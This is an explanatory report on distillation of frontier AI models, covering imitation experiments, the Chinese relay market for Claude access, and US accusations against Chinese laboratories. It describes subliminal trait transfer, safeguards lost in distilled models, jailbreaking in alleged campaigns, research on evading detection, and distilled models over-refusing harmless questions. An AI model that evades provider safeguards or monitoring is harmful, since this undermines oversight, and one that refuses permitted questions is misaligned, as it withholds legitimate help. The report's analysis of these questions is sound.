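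Training on a stronger model's outputs can even make the imitator worse. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger Qwen model's attempts at 5,000 coding tasks. Its score fell on all three benchmarks, including from 57.9% to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified. They then had the smaller model attempt the tasks itself, used the larger model to score every token it wrote, and trained it on those scores. This improved its results on all three benchmarks. One version of the method reached 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and another raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 35.9% to 39.4%.

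He and colleagues kept failed and unfinished runs in the data, and they expect that copying only successful ones would have recovered part of the loss. NVIDIA's team had removed unfinished and malformed runs, though not every unsuccessful one, and it had about 40 times as many runs. So copying an agent's runs can work, but the result depends on how much data the developer has and how clean it is. The better method in *SWE-OPD* also needs the teacher's token probabilities, so most customers of closed models would have to use coarser feedback, such as rubric grades.

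The base model also limits the gain. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) finds that a small set of carefully chosen runs can bring out an agent's skills if the base model already understands code and can use tools. NVIDIA's results suggest that a large set can partly make up for a weaker base model. A general-purpose Qwen model rose from 22.0% to 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while the coding model trained on the same runs reached 57.0% in the same test set-up. But in the other set-up, the coding model finished more than seven points ahead.

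### Hidden traits and lost safeguards

Training on a model's outputs can transfer traits that nobody meant to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues named one such effect subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes acquired the obsession. Cloud's team found this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen model.

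The researchers did not find subliminal learning when the teacher and student had different base models. Their explanation is that the instruction or training that gives the teacher its trait also slightly shifts its other outputs. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to reproduce those shifts becomes more like the teacher in other ways too. The same numbers have no such effect on a differently built network. The later paper links the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a concern for developers that distil within their own model family. A company that trains its own base model on Claude's text is unlikely to inherit traits this way, though it can still copy whatever the text openly displays.

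Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies build in against uses such as bioweapons development. The strongest measurement supporting this comes from *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), in which researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on the answers of Meditron-7B, a medical model. The Llama model gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful medical requests, compared with 23 before fine-tuning. But Meditron-7B itself gave unsafe answers to 33, so it had few safeguards to pass on.

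By contrast, Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitators became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT text, because they also copied its habit of declining questionable requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports mixed results. In one adversarial test, distilled models leaked private information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. But they refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary model refused about 0.5%, and they rarely declined questions about events after their training data ended.

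Some safeguards can't transfer to an imitator because they are not in the original model. For example, DeepSeek runs a separate risk-control system around R1, and a distiller who buys R1's answers does not get that system. When DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to defeat its safety training, the model gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time on its own and 4.3% of the time with the system.

Anthropic's claim is right about protections of this kind, and probably about students whose training data contains no refusals. A distiller who wants coding or mathematics ability has little reason to collect refusals. But the claim is too strong as a general rule about distilled models. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation usually measure the student's abilities and leave out safety. The experiments above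 also used fairly small research models, and a company that releases a product can add its own safety training.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

American officials and analysts often cite distillation to explain how Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with fewer advanced chips. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by an American policy organisation, tracks the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. By its approximate readings, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 appeared in January 2025, and 9 behind that November. A later comparison scores Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163. SCSP warns that benchmark data cannot separate gains from copying and gains from China's own engineering,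 so these figures do not show how much of the narrowing is due to distillation.

The best argument that the imitator gains a large share of the original's ability starts from computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of it. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power, and DeepSeek's comparison found that a small model could get better results from a strong teacher's traces while using much less. A developer short of chips would therefore have good reason to buy such traces. The benefit may also accumulate. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, argues that distillation gives the copier a better starting point for its next models, especially as AI takes over more of AI research. One unnamed US official told Reuters, for *China Taps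 US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed.

Sceptics can point to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built before R1. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the required format, raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any fine-tuning on example solutions. Because the base model might already have absorbed other models' reasoning from the web, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3%, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek has an interest in this conclusion, and a seven-billion-parameter model is much smaller than R1, but the result shows that reasoning can improve substantially without a teacher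 model.

The imitation experiments also support the sceptics because every successful student, including Alpaca, depended on a capable pretrained model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that improving the base model helped more than further imitation. Results from training on reasoning traces have since weakened that conclusion for mathematics and coding, but s1 would not have worked on a base model that knew little mathematics. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) likewise treated it as one of several ways Chinese companies could acquire American know-how, along with cyber intrusions and insiders.

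The size of the alleged campaigns is weak evidence of how much the imitators gained. SCSP relays Anthropic's figures of more than 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba and 150,000 for DeepSeek, yet s1 got most of its improvement from 1,000 examples, and the Qwen student in *SWE-OPD* got worse after copying thousands of runs. A real estimate would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, and only the developers have the data to do that. The experiments make it plausible that distillation contributes substantially to reasoning and coding, particularly for developers short of computing power, but they don't establish that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed.

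## How does the resale market for model access work?

Relays serve both laboratories in China that want to distil Claude and students there who want help with a program, because Anthropic will not sell to either group. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's May 2026 study for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a market of professors, students, programmers and hobbyists that is much larger than the handful of laboratories American officials accuse of distillation.

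### Why people buy through relays

Anthropic requires customers to register with a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 the company also barred any business that is more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the business operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. China requires public AI services to register and pass a security assessment. According to Qian, most relays skip this process without punishment, and the Chinese government has shown little interest in keeping developers away from American models.

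A relay's customers need no account with the provider and can pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 such services and found that 40% also took cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models, though the firm could not confirm why. The trade is fairly open. Resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, according to Dagher, Xiao and Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in the business.

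Price attracts customers too. Qian gives the usual rate as one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan, or about two US cents, for each dollar of official credit, though Lenhard mistakenly converts it to 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent. These discounts hold only if the customer gets the named model and an honest token count.

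### Resellers that the providers approve

Many middlemen sell model access with the provider's agreement. Large cloud platforms sell other companies' models, and the American routing service OpenRouter lets customers use models from many developers through one account. Qian writes that legitimate services of this kind charge standard rates under transparent agreements. The blogger gogoduck912 puts OpenRouter's annual recurring revenue at $50 million by early 2026, five times its level in October 2025.

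The two kinds of business are hard to tell apart by their technology. Almost every relay that Lenhard examined used one of two free programs that ordinary companies also use to share their own accounts among staff. Lenhard considers a relay illegitimate when it loads stolen, leaked or pooled credentials into such a program and resells the access against the provider's terms.

An approved reseller can still make it hard for a provider to see who is using its model. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese developers also sent distillation requests through cloud providers and through aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user. But the provider has some leverage over an approved reseller, because the reseller could lose its contract.

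### From account suppliers to customers

The supply chain begins with merchants who sell accounts in bulk and others who sell the phone numbers and payment cards that accounts need. Pool operators buy dozens or hundreds of accounts, spread requests across them, and switch to another when a provider closes one. Relays buy access from the pools and add a Chinese-language website, billing and customer support. They also sell wholesale to smaller resellers, who sell to individuals on shopping sites. Many operators run both a pool and a relay, according to Lenhard, but Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain.

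Some resold access comes from break-ins. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that searched the internet for exposed AI systems, checked which ones worked and sold access to them. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Willison (2026) was wary of putting his AI applications online in case strangers ran up large bills. The relay market has made him warier, because anyone who finds an unprotected application can now profit from it.

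When a provider closes an account, the pool loses only that account. When a relay disappears, its customers can move to another one and its suppliers can sell to someone else. Qian estimates a replacement can be running within hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a distillation campaign in which traffic quickly moved to a second pool after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the accounts involved were also carrying requests from other companies. The three US agencies say distillers have automated this kind of switch.

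Banning an account also cuts off everyone who shares it, whatever they were using it for. Anthropic investigated one account after someone used it to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its operator had logged in through proxies also used by an account farm that Anthropic had banned.

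### Three sources of income

Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because a relay can earn money from the same request in three ways. The first is the margin between what the relay pays for access and what it charges. Operators collect free trial credit, resell unused quotas, exploit discounts for companies and universities, or split one subscription among several people. Subscriptions appeal to relays because the price is flat, while API customers pay for every token. If, hypothetically, a $200 subscription allowed usage worth $3,000 at API prices, a relay that sold all of it at a tenth of the API price would take in $300 and keep $100. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the relay almost nothing, but Qian could not establish what share of the supply they make up.

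A relay can also deliver less than it charges for. It can answer with a cheaper model, a practice Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found to be widespread in their audit. It can also make the customer pay more than necessary for tokens. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for the repeated part if it is still in their cache (a temporary store). A relay that moves the customer between accounts loses the cache, and the discount with it.

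Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens at each step. Over 20 steps it sends

10,000 + 11,000 + … + 29,000 = 390,000 tokens

Only 29,000 of the 390,000 input tokens are new, and the other 361,000 could be read from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a direct customer pays the equivalent of 29,000 + 36,100 = 65,100 ordinary tokens. The relay's customer pays for all 390,000 at, say, a tenth of the official price, the equivalent of 39,000 ordinary tokens. The advertised 90% discount therefore saves the customer only 40% on input. Qian says that some of this waste is a side effect of rotating accounts and some may be deliberate, and that outsiders can't easily tell which.

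The third source is the sale of logs. A coding agent's log can contain the programmer's request, parts of the company's code, every command and its result, and answers that a person has checked. A developer training a student model to work as an agent needs such records, and would otherwise have to invent the tasks and pay the provider for the runs. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers offer cheap access only to bring in customers and make their real profit from the logs.

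### Do AI developers buy the logs?

Qian did not verify that relays systematically sell logs to AI developers, and parts of the study rest on informal conversations. Qian argues that relays can't charge as little as 5% or 10% of the official rate without selling logs. That inference is weak because stolen accounts are nearly free and shared subscriptions can be very cheap, so a relay could charge such prices without selling logs.

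*China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays, citing fears of privacy breaches and illicit data trading. In September Anthropic said that laboratories buy transcripts from resellers, including relay operators who save their customers' exchanges without consent. This is the most direct claim available, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and named no sellers. Also, its own servers would record the original exchanges but not a later sale.

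That same month, a researcher, Chaofan Shou, reported finding sensitive credentials in about six terabytes of session data from a Chinese relay. The Russian technology site iXBT covered the finding in Dexter (2026), *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора*. The headline describes the data as bought, but the text describes it only as obtained. If Shou did buy it, at least one relay's logs were for sale to outsiders, but we still would not know whether any AI developers bought them.

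Lenhard also quotes forum posts that describe distillation of Claude as an industry worth billions of yuan, with specialised intermediaries. All of these posts come from one anonymous account, so they are weak evidence. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that some developers train on logs bought from relays, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many do so or how much data they buy.

### Measuring the relays

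The best figures on the size of the market come from the security firm Team Cymru. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. The 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so any one host could remove only a small part of the market.

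All but 58 of those 10,867 relays ran either an older program or its successor. The successor's public page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Of these, 15 sell access through relays, seven sell connections through home internet addresses, and two sell accounts. Suppliers at several levels of the chain evidently advertise to the same operators.

The count of 80,000 may be too low, because Lenhard's relays mostly ran different software and the two surveys probably cover different parts of the market. But some of the servers counted may not be businesses. Qian mentions developers who build private relays to keep their data away from commercial relays.

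Team Cymru also studied the traffic of one cluster hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to its 304 relays. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Those 81 gigabytes are less than 1% of what customers uploaded to the cluster, so most of the traffic probably went to other providers or through further middlemen.

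The researchers considered the volume sent to Anthropic consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not confirm distillation because they could not read the prompts or answers. The ratio of data sent to data received doesn't show whether distillation occurred either. If the coding agent in the earlier example writes 300 tokens at each of its 20 steps, it sends 390,000 tokens and receives 6,000, a ratio of 65 to 1. Network traffic is measured in bytes, not tokens, but the comparison suggests that ordinary programming could easily produce such a ratio. So could a laboratory collecting an agent's runs. But a distiller that sent short questions to collect long chains of reasoning would download more than it uploaded.

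### What customers risk

Programmers often give an agent the passwords and keys it needs, and these pass through the relay along with the code. Dexter reports that Shou found working credentials that could open systems at Chinese state organisations and at companies including Xiaomi, Huawei, the carmaker NIO and MiniMax. Requests to a relay can also contain settings for private networks and keys to cloud services. Someone who obtains a log of these requests could use the credentials in it to enter a company's systems without having to find a weakness in its defences. Qian reports that some developers also warn of fraud and blackmail based on leaked prompts.

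A customer who suspects any of this has little recourse. The provider has no contract with the customer and may not know the customer exists. The relay usually operates without the registration that Chinese rules require, and it can close or change its name. Cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse. A customer who switches to another relay can't make the old one delete its logs.

### Does blocking feed the market?

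Qian argues that each check an AI company adds creates another service for people to sell, just as China's internet censorship created a business in virtual private networks. Blocking can also weaken safety monitoring, because a provider can't trace a harmful request through a relay to its sender. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could use the same route as a student. Identity checks also lead suppliers to recruit people in poorer countries to verify accounts. Fraudsters can later use the recruits' faces to open bank accounts, leaving the recruits with the legal consequences.

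Anthropic defends its restrictions on grounds of national security. It says that foreign laboratories can put distilled abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards. The restrictions can serve that purpose even if many people get past them, as long as they make large-scale data collection slower or more expensive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that newer methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. That is the company's own estimate. It concerns training data, so relays could become much less useful to distillers while still serving programmers.

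Qian's argument explains part of the demand, but lifting the regional bans would probably not end the market. People who only want a lawful way to pay would leave the relays. Someone who now pays a tenth of the official price would have little reason to pay full price, and Qian describes Chinese developers as short of capital. The discounts come from free credit, flat-rate subscriptions, fraud and the possible value of the logs, all of which would still exist if Anthropic started selling in China.

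## What is known about distillation campaigns against frontier models?

Most public information about large distillation campaigns comes from the US government and from companies that say rivals copied their models. A provider can see the requests that reach its servers but not what the sender does with the answers, and the sender has little reason to publish its training records. Some Chinese research papers supply part of the missing information by describing how they trained models on the outputs of American ones.

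### The first accusations

In January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no details. In February 2026, with DeepSeek about to launch another model, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a letter that, according to The Information, accused DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models.

Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. That volume alone is weak evidence of an attack, because a business that sends Gemini one request a minute would reach it in ten weeks. Google presumably also relied on the content or pattern of the queries.

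### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories by name and gave a figure for each.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought | Main grounds for naming the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading against rubrics, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
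| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence". It used network addresses and metadata, the information that accompanies a request, such as when it was sent and from what software. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods.

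Outsiders can't repeat that work, so they have to take the attribution on trust. Anthropic wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but its post contains only conclusions, totals and one sample prompt, which approximates the real ones. Anthropic had reasons to withhold the metadata, since publishing it might have exposed customers or shown distillers what to hide.

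The three laboratories together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which gives an average of

(150,000 + 3,400,000 + 13,000,000) / 24,000 ≈ 690 exchanges per account

The figure of 690 is low, since the dozen or so customers of the relay that Anthropic traced through a grant application may each have passed it within a week. A limit on each account strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore have stopped many ordinary programmers too. To find the campaigns, Anthropic had to notice what thousands of accounts with modest use had in common, which is why much of its case rests on payment methods, timing and repeated prompts.

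The number of exchanges per account also varied widely around the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, Moonshot's accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, and the remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600.

MiniMax had by far the most exchanges, at 13 million, but an exchange with a coding agent may be only one step of a task. NVIDIA's coding runs averaged 58 to 131 turns. At that length, 13 million exchanges would make roughly 100,000 to 220,000 runs, about as many as in NVIDIA's whole *Open-SWE-Traces* collection. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than the 800,000 samples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. But they may have mattered more than one would expect from their number, because rubric grading helps a student model in a different way from example answers.

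Anthropic's account of MiniMax is the most informative of the three because Anthropic was watching the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax may have wanted to distill the best model available, or its programmers may have wanted the newest tool for their own work. US agencies later alleged that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development, so some of the 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary programming, though Anthropic doesn't break the figure down.

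### From the White House memo to Kimi K3

The US government made its own accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser. Kratsios wrote that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns, as quoted by PC Gamer. According to the memo's text in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Kratsios also says, in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The word "appear" leaves open how capable the copies really are.

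The memo may not be independent confirmation of Anthropic's account. Anthropic had said in February that it was passing technical indicators to the authorities, and the memo's figure of "tens of thousands" of accounts could have come from Anthropic's post. The government may have had its own intelligence, but the memo's published wording doesn't distinguish that from information Anthropic supplied.

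In a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged total is larger than that of the three campaigns in the February disclosure combined. According to a report on the letter carried by Euronext, the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. That comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 a day for each account on average, which is no more than a programmer makes with a coding agent.

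Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it performed at a world-class level on several benchmarks, according to the background note in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Within eight days, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Claude Fable 5. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended legitimate distillation in the same statement and objected only to large-scale, covert campaigns to take proprietary technology.

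Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3 came out. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but probably too little to pretrain a frontier model, so any Fable 5 answers Moonshot used most likely affected only the last stages of K3's training.

### What the September advisory alleges

In an advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies' allegations against each company are as follows.

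| Company | Period | Models it distilled, according to the agencies | Purpose or amount alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3, with data on legal work, writing, question answering and agents |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and Grok Code Fast-1 | Training Kimi-K2 on GPT-4o data and Kimi-K3 on Fable 5 data; software engineering and mathematics |
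| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, and creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Coding and agent functions for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of data |

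The passages on the individual companies list teacher models and skills, but they include no sample prompts or account records that would let a reader check the attribution. They also contain mistakes, or at least loose labels. The agencies note that R1 came out in early 2025, and they say DeepSeek's campaign ended in "mid-2025". GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, too late to train the original R1 or to fall within the campaign. Of the twelve models on the list, only some of the GPT-4 family existed when R1 appeared. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro about three weeks after MiniMax released M2.

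DeepSeek and MiniMax both released updated versions under nearly the same names, so the agencies may have meant those. Most of the allegation could then still be true, but the list would provide little evidence about the original R1, which surprised the industry in January 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. It also includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana.

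The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data acquired through distillation, but that data may have cost little. At the illustrative figures used earlier (5,000 tokens an answer and $10 per million tokens), the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost $7,500. DeepSeek may have bought far more from other providers, but it would have had to buy several hundred times as much to change the total significantly. The agencies' objection is stronger if it is about what DeepSeek saved, because producing such data without a teacher could have cost much more than buying it.

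The agencies also infer from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but to show that they depended on it, the agencies would need to compare it with everything else that went into the models, such as the companies' own reinforcement learning and pretraining data. If distillation were the core, it would also hold the companies back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew that conclusion on the day of the advisory, saying "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

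Chinese developers also differ in their need for distillation and their policies on it. The newsletter Interconnected argues that some laboratories distil because they lack data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay software engineers and consultants to produce training examples, and the shortage affects independent laboratories most. The Next Web reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, banned the distillation of rival models in 2023, though its engineers may not have followed the ban.

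### Papers that anyone can read

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. In November 2026 Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. These documents show distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies are building software to automate it and hiring people to prepare the training material.

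In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on a programming problem, then trained a smaller model to write such plans.

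A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can then train on that answer repeatedly. This makes an expensive query worth the price for a company short of computing power.

These admissions are more reliable than the accusations because the researchers had no obvious reason to invent them, but they establish less. The papers describe particular experiments, not the training of the flagship models that compete with Claude and GPT, and a few thousand o1 answers are far fewer than 13 million exchanges. Using GPT-4o in a paper also doesn't show that the researchers used fake accounts. Researchers who publish their method and name the teacher model are not hiding what they did, whether or not OpenAI's terms allow it.

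Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, finds that papers from 2024 to 2026 mainly target step-by-step reasoning, and that some research examines how to distill without being detected. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were training Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This gives some support to Anthropic's warning that distilled abilities can reach military users, although a paper or patent doesn't show that any army has deployed the system it describes.

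### From collected answers to a released model

Even if every attribution is correct, Anthropic's logs would show only that people at a laboratory sent prompts to Claude and received answers. They would not show whether the laboratory trained a model on the answers, whether it released that model, or whether the training made the model better. A laboratory that tried the data and discarded it as unhelpful would leave the same traces in the logs as one that used it to build its next model.

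Few ordinary customers would ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, or send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Such requests are good evidence that somebody meant to train a model. They don't show how well the training worked, so Anthropic's logs aren't enough to support its claim that the accused laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

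The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that Chinese models have undercut American ones on price for two years, and that the advisory presents this advantage as the proceeds of theft. It is still very likely that several Chinese laboratories collected answers from American models on a large scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported attacks on their own systems in the same month, and the Chinese papers confirm that researchers, including some at Alibaba, use outputs from American models for training.

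### How the accused have replied

The companies have told reporters very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's June letter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press after the September advisory, and Alibaba did not answer Reuters in November. The closest thing to a technical reply is in DeepSeek's R1 paper, which acknowledges that its base model may have absorbed other models' reasoning from the web. That describes accidental exposure during pretraining, whereas the agencies allege organised collection.

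The Chinese government has responded more often. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In May, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), which cites a report that the State Department had told its missions abroad to spread the accusations. China's commerce ministry issued a statement on 27 July, after American officials had threatened an investigation and sanctions, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

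The ministry gave its fullest reply on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The spokesperson accused the United States of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese firms. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson defended distillation in general but didn't say whether the six companies used fraudulent accounts, the allegation that separates them from a developer distilling its own model.

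Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. Reuters reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. It made no concrete commitments.

The agencies believe that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker charge than saying it directed them. Reuters found government documents that encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for China's factories, but none that tell companies to distil American models.

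### American developers who distil Chinese models

The commerce ministry also said that some American companies have disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. Xinhua's report names none of these companies, but NVIDIA is one American company that has distilled Chinese models. Its teacher models for *Open-SWE-Traces* came from MiniMax and Alibaba, two of the accused companies. The training is much the same as in the alleged campaigns, but both models are open-weight, so NVIDIA didn't need false accounts to use them.

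Stanford's Alpaca is a closer parallel because it relied on a closed model whose terms already restricted such use. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team's work with o1 answers is more like Alpaca than like a campaign run through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

American developers have also trained on text that other people wrote, much of it from the open web. The Next Web considers the agencies' distinction between scraping public pages and getting round access controls real but narrower than the advisory suggests. A laboratory wouldn't be getting round access controls if it trained on Claude conversations that users had posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. If Anthropic's February disclosure is right, the people using the 24,000 accounts it describes did get round them.

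## How do providers detect and hinder distillation?

A provider can try to find and close the accounts that distillers use, or change what the API returns to make the answers less useful for training. Finding the accounts is hard because a distiller's requests resemble those of ordinary customers. Changing the answers avoids that problem, but it often makes the product worse for those customers.

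### Patterns in the traffic

To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for heavy use concentrated on a few skills, very repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training a model. A sample prompt it published in February asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any consultancy might send this prompt for ordinary work, but Anthropic became suspicious because it kept receiving variations of it from many accounts at once, all aimed at one narrow skill.

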